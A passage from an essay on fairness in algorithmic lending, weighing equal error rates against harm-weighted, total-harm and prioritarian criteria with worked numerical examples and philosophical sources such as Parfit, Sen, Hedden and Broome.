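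In *AI and Housing Discrimination*, Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022) trained a model to reproduce lenders' decisions on American mortgage applications from 2019 and tested it on 572,326 applications. Adding a fairness constraint raised the model's approval rate from 10.7 to 28.4 per cent for black applicants and from 28.1 to 29.8 per cent for the others. Across all applicants, false positives rose by 362 per cent, from 4,551 to 21,039.

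But a false positive in this study is an applicant whom the model approved and the real lender had refused. The data do not record whether anyone repaid, so the increase does not directly measure defaults. Buijsman's guess of more than half is right about refusals. The published approval counts and accuracy rates imply that lenders had refused about 7,200 of the 12,494 black applicants whom the constrained model approved, or 57 per cent. Some of them might well have repaid. Zou and Khern-am-nuai argue that lenders had discriminated against black applicants, and if so, some of these false positives were qualified people whom the lenders should have approved.

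Whether the 7,200 loans would have done borrowers more harm than good depends on how many would have defaulted and how much default would have harmed them. If a default harms a borrower twice as much as a repaid loan helps one, the borrowers lose on balance when more than a third of them default. If it does eight times as much harm, the threshold falls to a ninth.

Buijsman is right that the net effect on borrowers matters more than the number of approvals. The case for prioritising false positives is weaker. Buijsman concedes that a lender could minimise them by refusing nearly everyone, and which error matters more depends on the sizes of b and d, which differ between loans. This study and the simulations in which black borrowers' scores fell also required equal approval rates, so neither shows that equal false negative rates would have done the same damage.

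### What default does to poorer borrowers

A lender deciding whether to lower its threshold needs to know whether borderline applicants gain or lose on average, but it does not need separate estimates of b and d. Trials that approve such applicants at random measure this average effect. In the South African trial, borderline borrowers benefited on average although only 71.5 per cent of them had repaid in full. If the estimate is right, the harm from a default there was less than about 2.5 times the gain from a repaid loan.

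British evidence on payday loans, which are small, short-term loans at very high interest, is much less favourable. In *How do payday loans affect borrowers?* (2019), Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt studied 99 per cent of the payday loans approved in the United Kingdom over two years. They compared people just above and just below lenders' cutoffs and found that a loan briefly gave borrowers more money to spend and encouraged them to borrow more elsewhere. In the following months, it caused a lasting rise in defaults and pushed people past their overdraft limits.

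These borrowers had passed the lenders' tests, so a lender's approval is poor evidence that a loan will help the borrower. The comparison is also directly relevant to setting thresholds, because it covers the people whom a slightly stricter lender would have refused. But it measures borrowers' finances, not their well-being, and a family might reasonably accept more debt later to get through an emergency now.

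Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, found that part of the damage comes from how other lenders react. Taking a loan from a British high-cost lender immediately and permanently lowered the average applicant's credit score. Such borrowers later defaulted more often, and ordinary lenders became less willing to lend to them. Borderline applicants, whose credit was already poor, saw no change in their scores.

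That difference matters for Ramnarayan's question about income. If poorer people more often have bad credit already, they have less of a reputation to lose by borrowing, and the simulated penalty of 150 points would be too large for many of them. Similarly, American payday borrowers' credit scores change by about the same amount whether they default or repay. But default can still do harm that a credit score doesn't capture, such as losing a car or going without food to pay a debt collector.

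As with refusals, the harm of a default depends on how many dollars the borrower loses and how much each dollar matters to them. With logarithmic utility, a default hurts someone earning $120,000 as much as someone earning $25,000 if the richer borrower loses 4.8 times as much money. Richer borrowers often have that much more to lose, including a house and access to cheap credit. Poorer borrowers have fewer assets for a lender to take, but also fewer savings to keep one missed payment from leading to another. None of these studies breaks down the effect of default by income, so they do not show which group suffers more.

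If poorer people suffer more from both wrongful refusals and defaults, a lender can equalize harm only by making fewer errors of both kinds in the poorer group. Changing the threshold cannot do this, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Ramnarayan warned that equalizing both harms could make a lender's decisions far less accurate. Better predictions would reduce both errors, but a lender can also make default less harmful, such as by capping late fees or letting people reschedule their payments. In the example with invented numbers, reducing a borrower's loss from $80 to $20 lowers the threshold for someone on $25,000 from 0.88 to 0.72, if the lender's own losses stay the same.

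## Equal harm, least total harm or priority to the worst-off

A lender that accepts the harm weights still has to decide how to use them. It could equalize expected harm across groups, as equalized financial impact requires, minimize total harm, or give extra importance to the worst-off applicants. These aims can lead to different lending decisions even when everyone agrees how much each refusal hurts.

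### Dividing 400 wrongful refusals

The two groups in this example again earn $25,000 and $120,000, with harm weights of 4.8 and 1, and each has 1,000 qualified applicants. The lender cannot avoid refusing 400 qualified applicants in total, but it can choose how many come from each group.

| | Refused, income $25,000 | Refused, income $120,000 | Harm to poorer group | Harm to richer group | Total harm |
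|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal rates** | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 960 | 200 | 1,160 |
| **Equal harm** | 69 (7%) | 331 (33%) | 331 | 331 | 662 |
| **Least total harm** | 0 (0%) | 400 (40%) | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Equal harm does much less damage than equal rates, but it does not minimize total harm. Moving each of the remaining 69 refusals from the poorer group to the richer one would save another 3.8 units. The reason to choose equal harm instead must be that it would be unfair for the richer applicants to bear all of the lender's mistakes, even though each of them loses less.

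Least total harm gives such a lopsided result because it assumes the lender can avoid one wrongful refusal in one group by making one more in the other. In practice, as a lender approves weaker applicants, it takes on more defaults for each qualified person it approves. A lender that weighs those defaults against the harm of refusals would therefore wrongly refuse some people in both groups, and the groups' error rates and expected harms need not be equal.

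### Levelling down

A lender with false negative rates of 20 per cent in both groups can satisfy equalized financial impact by raising the richer group's rate to 96 per cent. The lender then denies loans to another 760 people, total harm rises from 1,160 to 1,920 units, and nobody in the poorer group benefits.

Parfit (1995) named this problem the levelling-down objection in *Equality or Priority?* and directed it at the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, removing an inequality must make things better in at least one way, however it happens. It would be good in one way if a disaster ruined the better-off and helped nobody, or if everyone who could see went blind. Most egalitarians also care about well-being, so they would not recommend blinding anyone, but Parfit objects that they must still see something good in it.

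Some egalitarians accept this consequence. Larry Temkin thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that the levelling-down objection can be resisted. He attacks the assumption behind it, that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for somebody. For example, it seems bad if the worst murderers live happier lives than saints, although this may harm neither group. Parfit did not believe that anyone deserves to suffer, but he granted that the example weakens the assumption. He concluded that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

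A more moderate egalitarian can say that levelling down is never better on balance. Suppose everyone has a well-being of 100. The moderate prefers a society where half have 100 and half have 200, because nobody loses. But the moderate may reject one where half have 70 and half have 200, even though the average is higher, because the inequality comes at the expense of the worse-off. Parfit (2012) later replied that even if a moral theory reaches the right verdict, we can still reject it for giving implausible reasons, such as that universal blindness would be an improvement in one respect.

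A lender can avoid this dispute by treating equality as something it owes to applicants. Parfit allowed that people who are worse off through no fault of their own might have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have the others brought down. On this view, the lender with equal rates of 20 per cent wrongs its poorer applicants, and turning away 760 richer ones does not correct that wrong. Ramnarayan's equation cannot express this view, because a lender can satisfy it either by helping poorer applicants or by harming richer ones.

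Few banks would refuse 96 per cent of their good customers, but milder levelling down is common. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains that this happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness rule. Accuracy falls least when they change decisions the model was unsure about. Reversing some of these in each group narrows the gap by making the disadvantaged group better off and the advantaged group worse off.

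Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that narrowing the gap between groups can worsen results for one of them. On German credit data, one toolkit narrowed the gap between men and women by improving results for women and worsening them for men. Developers often report only the size of the remaining gap, so readers can't tell which group's results got worse.

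A profit-seeking lender has the same incentive. Its borderline customers bring in almost no expected profit, so it loses very little by refusing a few more of them in the richer group. Harm weights reduce this incentive somewhat, because approving one more qualified applicant with an income of $25,000 narrows the gap by 4.8 units, while refusing one more with an income of $120,000 narrows it by only 1 unit.

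Not every loss to the richer group is levelling down. When the lender with 400 unavoidable refusals moves from equal rates to equal harm, it refuses 131 more applicants from the richer group so that it can lend to 131 more from the poorer group. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes such losses, which are caused by a limited number of places or loans, from losses that a fairness method adds unnecessarily.

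Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum standard for every group. For a lender, this could be a cap on expected harm of 0.48 units per qualified applicant. With equal false negative rates of 20 per cent, the richer group is at 0.2, well below the cap, so nothing changes for it. The poorer group is at 0.96, so the lender has to halve that group's rate to 10 per cent. Refusing more applicants from the richer group would not help the lender comply. The drawbacks are that somebody has to choose the cap and that the lender pays the whole cost of the improvement. In Mittelstadt and colleagues' experiments, reaching a given degree of equality through minimum standards usually reduced accuracy more than the standard methods did.

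*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that criteria based on a minimum threshold or on the worst-off can still level down if they require groups to match. A lender told to keep the same share of two groups above some minimum could comply by lowering the share in both.

Another option is to minimise the harm in whichever group suffers most. With 400 refusals to divide, this gives the same answer as equal harm, because any other division leaves one group with more than 331 units of harm. But a lender following it would never raise the richer group's rate to 96 per cent, because doing so would not reduce the harm to the group that suffers most. So someone attracted to equal harm can keep its result in the ordinary case without accepting levelling down.

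Levelling down can occasionally be a good tactic. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed the pressure this created. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could likewise lower a model's performance for the advantaged group to force a company to fix it for everyone. For a lender, that would mean refusing creditworthy applicants in the hope of a better model later, and those applicants would need a convincing reason to accept this.

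### Two reasons to favour poorer applicants

Parfit's alternative to equality is the Priority View, which philosophers now call prioritarianism. It holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A prioritarian does not object to inequality in itself. Parfit compares the worse-off to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe because of the altitude and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down. Levelling down therefore does no good at all on this view.

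The Priority View is easy to confuse with diminishing marginal utility because both favour the poor. Diminishing marginal utility is the factual claim that an extra dollar usually improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's. The Priority View is the moral claim that a poor person's gain in well-being matters more than a rich person's gain of the same size. A lender that accepts only the factual claim should minimise total harm, while one that accepts both should also weight each harm by how badly off the applicant is.

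With harm weights of 4.8 and 1, minimizing total harm and giving priority to the worst-off both mean refusing only richer applicants. They can lead to different choices when a loan does more for the rich. Suppose richer applicants have such good uses for the money that refusing a poorer one does only 0.7 units of harm, compared with one unit for a richer one. If the lender again has 400 refusals to divide, refusing only poorer applicants causes the least total harm, 280 units, while refusing only richer ones causes 400. A prioritarian would still refuse the richer ones if well-being matters more than about 1.43 times as much when it goes to someone on $25,000. Equal harm would require 235 refusals in the poorer group and 165 in the richer one. The poorer group would then have the higher false negative rate, even though Ramnarayan designed the criterion with poorer groups in mind.

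Parfit discusses a similar choice from Thomas Nagel. A parent can move to a city where a disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where a healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, but adds that a large enough benefit to the other could outweigh this. The Priority View does not specify how large, so a lender using it would have to choose another number besides η. The lender would also have to avoid counting the same concern twice, because estimates of η taken from tax schedules, for example, may already include legislators' wish to favour the worst-off.

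The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle is more extreme, because it gives absolute priority to the worst-off. Applied directly to the lender, it would protect poorer applicants even if a refusal did almost no harm to each of them and great harm to each richer applicant. But Rawls did not intend it for decisions like this. As Parfit explains, it applies to the basic structure of society, alongside principles of equal liberty and opportunity, and concerns a representative member of the worst-off group instead of particular individuals. It also concerns people's shares of goods such as income, not their well-being.

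Equal harm compares only what applicants lose through the lender's mistakes, while priority to the worst-off compares how well their lives go overall. If a loan would add $5,000 a year, a refused applicant on $120,000 still has four times the income of an applicant on $25,000 who gets the loan. Priority to the worst-off would therefore let the richer group bear all 400 refusals. Equal harm makes more sense if a lender is responsible for the harm it does but not for inequalities that existed before anyone applied.

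### Sen and Frankfurt on diminishing marginal utility

Sen (1979) argued in *Equality of What?* that diminishing marginal utility leads to equality only if everyone gets the same well-being from the same income. In that case, a dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor increases total well-being until everyone has the same. Someone who wants only to maximize the total would then favor equality without valuing it for itself. But maximizing the total requires equalizing marginal utilities, and if people differ, this can leave them with very unequal lives.

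In Sen's example, a disabled person gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. If the two share $90,000 and utility is logarithmic, total utility is greatest when the disabled person gets $30,000 and the other gets $60,000, because an extra dollar then adds the same utility for each of them. The disabled person is worse off both because they have less money and because they get less utility from any given income.

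Suppose two people both earn $25,000, but one has an illness that limits what she can do with a car, so a car loan would improve her life half as much. If a lender had to refuse one of them and wanted to minimise total harm, it would refuse her, because the refusal would hurt her less. Weights based on income alone avoid this result only because they don't account for the illness.

Sen thought total well-being was too narrow a concern, even for someone who believes that only well-being matters. But he did not claim that the disadvantaged person must always come first. A view that gives weight both to how badly off people are and to how much they would gain already departs from maximising the total.

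The philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the same argument for equality in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). Like Sen, he denied that everyone gets the same benefit from money. He also denied that each extra dollar always brings less benefit than the one before. For someone saving up for a purchase, the dollar that completes it can be worth more than any earlier dollar. In an extreme case, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, and there are only forty units. If they share equally, all ten die, but an unequal division could save eight.

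Loans often have thresholds of this kind, because the borrower needs enough money to buy a particular thing. If ten applicants each need $5,000 for a car and a lender has $20,000, lending $2,000 to each of them buys no cars, but lending $5,000 to four of them buys four. Thresholds can also make a refusal worse for the richer of two applicants. A $5,000 loan might be all that someone earning $40,000 still needs to pay for a nursing course, while someone earning $25,000 would still be far short of the fees with the same loan. The harm weights describe only averages, so such cases don't refute them, but they are a reason not to trust a smooth curve for large loans with a specific purpose.

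Frankfurt concluded that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not whether they have the same. A lender could apply this by protecting applicants whom a refusal would leave below an adequate income. But if it only maximised the number of people above that threshold, it could neglect the poorest. Suppose the threshold is $30,000 and a loan adds $5,000 a year to an applicant's income. A loan would lift an applicant on $26,000 above the threshold but not one on $15,000, so the lender would favour the better-off applicant. A prioritarian would favour the poorer one if the loan did them at least as much good.

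### Alpha fairness

Economists combine concern for total well-being with concern for the worse-off in a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's well-being into one number by which policies can be ranked. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, used a well-known family of these functions to find out when equal opportunity is the best policy. If person i has well-being uᵢ, social welfare is

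W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1.

The number α plays the same role for well-being as η does for money. A small gain to someone with well-being u counts in proportion to u^(−α). At α = 0, every gain counts equally and the function adds up well-being. At α = 1, a gain counts half as much if the recipient is twice as well off. As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters.

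Suppose someone has well-being b without a loan and can expect to gain a from getting one. Approving that person raises social welfare by

Δ = [(a + b)^(1−α) − b^(1−α)]/(1 − α), or log(a + b) − log b when α = 1.

Chen, Hooker and Leben prove that a lender with a fixed number of loans maximises social welfare by giving them to the applicants with the highest Δ. For example, one applicant might have a well-being of 1 and gain 0.5 from a loan, while another has a well-being of 4 and would gain 1. At α = 0, Δ is the gain in well-being, so the better-off applicant gets the loan. At α = 1, Δ is the gain in the logarithm of well-being, which is about 0.41 for the worse-off applicant and 0.22 for the better-off one, so the worse-off applicant gets it. The choice switches when α is about 0.54.

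To compare groups, they assume that a third of applicants belong to a disadvantaged group. Everyone in that group starts with the same low level of well-being, and everyone else starts with the same higher level. Within each group, the gain from being selected is spread evenly over a range. In the first of three scenarios, the disadvantaged tend to gain less than others, as when candidates with less obvious qualifications get job interviews but not jobs. In the second, some of the disadvantaged gain more than anyone else, like talented students from poor families who go to university. The third resembles mortgage lending, where being selected leaves many of the disadvantaged worse off because they default and lose their homes.

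Chen, Hooker and Leben assume that 65 per cent of the advantaged group and 50 per cent of the disadvantaged group are qualified. If the lender can approve only 25 per cent of all applicants, it has to refuse most of the qualified ones. The table gives the false negative rates that would result if the lender maximised total well-being (α = 0).

| Scenario | Gain, advantaged | Gain, disadvantaged | False negative rate, advantaged | False negative rate, disadvantaged |
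|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Job interviews** | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 42% | 100% |
| **University places** | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 68% | 34% |
| **Mortgages** | 0.5 to 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.0 | 51% | 79% |

Equal opportunity would mean a rate of about 58 per cent in both groups. As α rises, the lender approves more of the disadvantaged group, so in the job and mortgage scenarios equal opportunity is the best policy at one value of α. It is never the best policy in the university scenario, because disadvantaged applicants already have the lower false negative rate at α = 0 and any extra concern for the worse-off lowers it further.

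Chen, Hooker and Leben also prove that whether equal opportunity is optimal depends on how many loans there are. If the lender can approve exactly as many people as are qualified, equal opportunity is optimal only when the lender approves all the qualified applicants and nobody else, which leaves no room to favour either group. If the lender can approve many more, it usually approves every qualified applicant, so both false negative rates are zero. Equal opportunity is therefore an informative standard mainly when loans are scarce. Even then, the α that justifies it is usually below 1, the value they describe as the most widely defended and applied. Someone who accepts α = 1 will usually want a lower false negative rate for the disadvantaged group, unless approval would harm many of its members.

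This supports Ramnarayan's suspicion that equal rates do too little for poorer groups, but it concerns a different problem. The model assumes that within each group, the lender approves every qualified applicant before any unqualified one, so false negatives come from a shortage of loans, not from mistaken predictions. A real lender would also have to consider that each reduction in the false negative rate brings in more people who default.

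The function also needs a meaningful zero for well-being, because it is undefined for negative values. Chen, Hooker and Leben suggest adding a constant to everyone's well-being if necessary, but the choice of constant can change the result. Suppose well-being is logarithmic and α = 1. If well-being is zero at an income of $1,000, a small gain in income counts 7.1 times as much for a person on $25,000 as for one on $120,000. If it is zero at $10,000, the gain counts 13 times as much. At α = 0, the ratio is 4.8 in both cases.

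*Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) extends the approach by proposing to train neural networks to maximise social welfare directly. It notes that a single value of α can produce a chosen degree of parity across several groups at once. The original function takes account of individuals but not groups. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) applies it twice, first to the people within each group and then to the resulting group scores. As a result, the best policy depends on who belongs to which group for most positive values of α.

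### Why fairness constraints and welfare can conflict

Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, asked whether someone who cares only about welfare could ever have a general reason to adopt a rule such as equal opportunity. They compare two decision-makers. One maximises accuracy subject to a fairness constraint. The other chooses as if from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which group they will belong to, and dislikes the risk of ending up in a group that fares badly. This second decision-maker maximises

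Σ p_g × φ(U_g),

where p_g is group g's share of the population, U_g is its average utility, and φ is an increasing function that flattens out if the decision-maker dislikes inequality between groups. If φ is a square root, two groups with utilities of 2 and 2 are better than two with 1 and 3.

In their example, a doctor decides whom to treat in two groups of the same size, knowing only which group each patient belongs to. Eighty per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B need treatment. A patient has a utility of 1 after the right decision and 0 after the wrong one.

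| Policy | Average utility, A | Average utility, B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Treat all of A and none of B** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% | 100% |
| **Treat everyone** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| **Treat half of each at random** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| **Treat nobody** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 100% | 100% |

The first policy is best for both groups and gives them equal utility. But it treats every patient in A who needs treatment and none of those in B who need it. The doctor can satisfy equal opportunity only by treating the same share of each group, which always makes at least one group worse off than under the first policy. Relaxing the constraint hardly helps, because the first policy violates any version that allows a gap of less than 100 percentage points.

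This conflict arises even when harm weights are equal, meaning that a mistake harms every patient the same amount. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* proves that with equal weights, equalized odds gives both groups the same average utility among people who need the treatment and among people who don't. It can still lower the average for both groups. Equalized financial impact also fails in the example, because the best policy causes some harm from false negatives in B but none in A, and no positive harm weights can make those amounts equal.

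Liang and Lu generalise the result to equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates, equalized odds and equal approval rates. Any decision-maker who uses one of these constraints and any who maximises welfare will choose differently in some population. The proof assumes only that the best decision is not the same for everyone. Loans meet this condition if borrowers gain by repaying and lose by defaulting.

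The theorem does not establish how often the two approaches conflict. If 80 per cent of both groups needed treatment, treating everyone would maximise welfare and satisfy every constraint. Real lenders also know far more about applicants than which group they belong to, so they rarely face a choice as stark as the doctor's. But the theorem does rule out defending equal opportunity on the ground that it always maximises welfare. Liang and Lu conclude that such constraints may still be right but need a different justification.

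They also suggest a compromise in which a decision-maker maximises benefits minus a penalty for unfairness. A strict constraint is equivalent to an infinite penalty for any violation. If a welfare maximiser uses the square root as φ, the penalty for utilities of 1 and 3 is about 0.05, which is the square root of their average, √2, minus the average of √1 and √3. A lender could choose an intermediate penalty, such as one that grows with the difference in expected harm. The lender would then tolerate a small difference when removing it would hurt many people.

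### The weights implied by a lender's decisions

Harm weights can also be inferred from a lender's existing decisions, to show whose well-being the lender would have to value most for those decisions to be best for society. In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, Hu and Chen (2018) imagine a planner who has as many loans to give as a lender's model approves, and who maximises the sum of everyone's utility, with each person's utility multiplied by a welfare weight. They ask which weights would lead the planner to approve the same people as the model.

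If a loan improves every applicant's life equally, the weights need to rise only with the model's score. If it does less for richer people, the weights also have to rise with income. Hu and Chen prove that they take the form

welfare weight = f(score) × k/Δu(income),

where f is any increasing function, k is a constant and Δu is the gain in utility from a loan at that income. Suppose two applicants have the same score, but the loan would do 4.8 times as much for the one on $25,000 as for the one on $120,000. A model that ranks them equally is right, from the planner's point of view, only if the richer applicant's well-being matters 4.8 times as much. An ordinary credit score therefore makes sense as a social policy only on a view that reverses prioritarianism.

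A fairness constraint shifts these weights. Suppose the lender had a threshold of 80 per cent for everyone and lowers it to 60 per cent for the poorer group. A poorer applicant with a 60 per cent chance of repaying now ranks level with a richer one at 80 per cent. When both have an 80 per cent chance, the poorer one ranks higher, so the richer one's implied weight no longer has to be 4.8 times as large. The method can show which way a fairness rule moves the weights, but it cannot by itself produce a new ratio to compare with 4.8, because that ratio depends on f, which cannot be inferred from the lender's decisions.

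The weights also do not show whose life the lender thinks matters more. A bank may rank the two applicants equally only because it expects the same profit from each. The calculation is most useful to a government, which may have to decide whether it is willing to defend the weights its own loan programme implies.

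## Whether unequal harm is unfair or only worse

A lender that wrongly refuses 20 per cent of each group can do 960 units of harm to applicants with incomes of $25,000 and 200 to applicants with incomes of $120,000. Almost everyone would agree that less harm to the poorer group would be better, but it is less obvious that the lender treats that group unfairly. The lender can weigh the harm against defaults and profits if it is only regrettable, but owes its poorer applicants a remedy if it is unfair, perhaps even one that does not minimise total harm.

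The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses both comparative complaints, which are about how people fare relative to others, and non-comparative ones. It attaches little importance to whether they are called matters of "fairness" or "justice". An applicant who says "I would have repaid you" makes a non-comparative complaint, which rich and poor applicants can both make. Ramnarayan's complaint is comparative because it depends on the richer group suffering less, so anyone who shares it has to explain why that comparison matters.

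### Unequal errors without unfairness

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that unequal error rates do not make a prediction unfair. Imagine that everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. Someone has to predict how each coin will land. The best method is to read the label and predict heads if the chance is above 50 per cent. Suppose the coins turn out like this:

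| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of heads** | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 |
| **People whose coins land heads** | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| **False negative rate** | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| **False positive rate** | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

People in room B whose coins land heads are four times as likely to get the wrong prediction as those in room A, because their coins are harder to predict. Yet the method ignores which room a person is in, and no other method could do better. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal error rates. He considers eleven statistical criteria and rejects all but calibration, which requires a score to match the actual frequency in every group. In either room, for example, 75 per cent of people with a score of 75 per cent must get heads.

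The philosopher Robert Long similarly considers false positive rates morally irrelevant. He had in mind software that predicts reoffending, where a false positive is a harmless person labelled dangerous. The equivalent mistake in lending is a false negative.

Someone might distrust false negative rates because a group's rate can fall even if the lender treats earlier applicants no differently. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 20 of a group's 100 qualified applicants. If another 100 members of the group, all with excellent credit, then apply and the lender approves them all, the group's false negative rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

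Both examples count against equal harm as much as against equal rates, because the two criteria coincide when harm weights are equal. If every wrongful refusal does one unit of harm, the average harm in the last example also halves, from 0.2 to 0.1 units per qualified applicant. If wrong predictions of tails hurt everyone equally, the harm in room B is four times the harm in room A.

But Hedden writes mainly about prediction, and Ramnarayan mainly about the decision to lend. Hedden says that a fair prediction can be used unfairly, and that the remedy may then be to change the decision, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups. A lender could therefore accept everything Hedden says about credit scores and still think it should approve poorer applicants at lower scores.

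Hedden adds that attaching prizes to the predictions would not make the coin game unfair. That is plausible because everyone had the same chance of ending up in either room. People do not have the same chance of ending up with each income, and Hedden acknowledges that real groups, unlike rooms, may have been the basis of past oppression and can affect how their members behave.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò and others, who argue that different kinds of prediction need different standards of fairness. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a credit score mostly describes how other people with similar records behaved. An immigrant with no local credit history gets a poor score because of what the lender knows about others, and can reasonably complain if this happens to immigrants more often than to other people. That is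 a good reason to care about how often a lender makes mistakes in each group, but not a reason to think the mistakes are worse for people with low incomes.

Thomsen, who judges algorithms by the harm they do, adds that unequal accuracy is harmful only if it could have been avoided. When software diagnoses 99 per cent of one group correctly and 95 per cent of another, its lower accuracy harms the second group if better training would have helped, but not if nobody could have made it more accurate for them.

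Judging by harm alone is the clearest version of the view that unequal harm is only worse rather than unfair. Minimising total harm can mean refusing only richer applicants, so this approach can favour poorer applicants more than Ramnarayan does.

### What unequal errors may reveal

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes a position between Hedden's and the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair. Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A lender that sets a high threshold accepts many wrongful refusals to avoid a few defaults. If it does so for only one group, it may care less about that group's good applicants. As Hedden notes, Hellman treats an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness and does not require the ratios to be equal. The coin game supports that caution, because the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B even though both rooms use the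 same threshold.

Suppose a lender has a false negative rate of 20 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent in both groups. The ratio of false positives to false negatives is 1.5 in each, so Hellman's test gives no reason for suspicion. The lender then lowers its threshold for the poorer group, whose false negative rate falls to 10 per cent and whose false positive rate rises to 50 per cent. That group's ratio is now 5, and an auditor would want to know why the two groups differ.

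The lender could answer that wrongful refusals hurt the poorer group more. If so, the lender that passed the test was the one that gave too little weight to the poorer group's losses, because it treated a refusal that does 4.8 units of harm like one that does a single unit. Hellman's measure supports treating errors equally, but the worry behind it, that a decision-maker may care less about some people, is better addressed by comparing harm than by comparing errors. This answer would not excuse a lender that set a higher threshold for the poorer group.

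The philosopher David Gray Grant defends a revised version of equalized odds as a requirement of procedural fairness, meaning fairness in how decisions are made. The obvious comparison is with a criminal trial. No court can always reach the correct verdict, but innocent people can at least demand that their group does not give them a higher risk of conviction. Applied to loans, this reasoning supports equal false negative rates, because each qualified applicant can demand an equal chance of a correct decision, and approving them is correct whatever their income.

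However, courts do consider how much harm a mistake does. They usually demand stronger evidence to convict someone of a crime than to order them to pay compensation, because a wrongful conviction is worse. A defender of equal harm could say that lenders should likewise take more care to avoid mistakes that hurt more. But courts vary the standard with the kind of case, not with the person. They do not require more evidence to convict a parent of young children than a single person, although prison may do more damage to the parent's family. By analogy, a lender might take more care over emergency loans than over holiday loans, while treating rich and poor applicants for each alike.

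### What gives someone a claim to a loan

The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1990 that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A person has a claim to a good when there is a reason to give it to them because it is owed to them. Other reasons don't affect what is fair. If a medicine could save either a patient or a scientist about to make a great discovery, the discovery is a reason to save the scientist, but it doesn't strengthen the scientist's claim. When people with equal claims want something that cannot be divided, Broome thinks a lottery can be fair, because everyone at least gets an equal chance.

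Another philosopher, Sune Holm, has applied this theory to algorithms. Holm argues that the competing statistical criteria share the same idea of fairness and differ only in what gives people a claim. On this reading, a defender of equal opportunity thinks everyone who would repay has an equal claim to a loan.

The framework of Baumann and colleagues makes it possible to state the choice exactly. Besides a measure of utility, it contains a claim differentiator, J, which sorts people by the strength of their claims. Everyone with the same value of J has the same claim, and J can represent merit, need or desert. Under an egalitarian rule, average utility must then be the same in any two groups a and b among people with equal claims:

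E(utility | J = j, group a) = E(utility | J = j, group b).

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 qualified applicants. In the first, 800 earn $25,000 and 200 earn $120,000, and in the second the numbers are reversed. A lender wrongly refuses 20 per cent of qualified applicants at each income in each group. Whether this is fair depends on who has equal claims and on what the lender should measure.

| People with equal claims | What the lender compares | First group | Second group | Verdict |
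|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone who would repay** | Wrongful refusals | 200 | 200 | Fair |
| **Everyone who would repay** | Harm from wrongful refusals | 808 | 352 | Unfair |
| **People who would repay and have the same income** | Harm per qualified applicant | 0.96 at $25,000, 0.20 at $120,000 | 0.96 at $25,000, 0.20 at $120,000 | Fair |

Ramnarayan's position is in the middle row. On this view, everyone who would repay has the same claim to protection from harm, and income affects only how the lender measures that harm. Poorer applicants therefore don't have a stronger claim to a loan.

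Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that can support this. They hold that a decision rule is unfair if it gives different statistical prospects of benefit or harm to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. If only repayment justifies unequal outcomes, all qualified applicants should have the same prospects. But "the same prospects of harm" could mean the same probability of some harm, which would favour equal false negative rates, or the same expected amount of harm. The principle also does not specify whether income is one of the features that justify a difference.

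Using income to sort people by their claims, as in the last row, gives need less weight, because the lender then compares poor applicants only with other poor applicants. If everyone in one group earned $25,000 and everyone in the other $120,000, no one in one group could be compared with anyone in the other, and any pair of false negative rates would be acceptable. A lender that says poorer people have stronger claims also needs a rule for how much better to treat them, and Broome's idea of proportion provides one.

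Suppose that applicants with incomes of $25,000 have claims 4.8 times as strong as those of the richer group, and that each group has 1,000 qualified applicants. A lender with 1,160 loans has to refuse 840 of these people. For their chances of a loan to be proportional to the strength of their claims, 96 per cent of the poorer group and 20 per cent of the richer group would have to get one.

| | Refused, income $25,000 | Refused, income $120,000 |
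|---|---|---|
| **Equal rates** | 420 (42%) | 420 (42%) |
| **Equal harm** | 145 (14%) | 695 (70%) |
| **Chances in proportion to need** | 40 (4%) | 800 (80%) |

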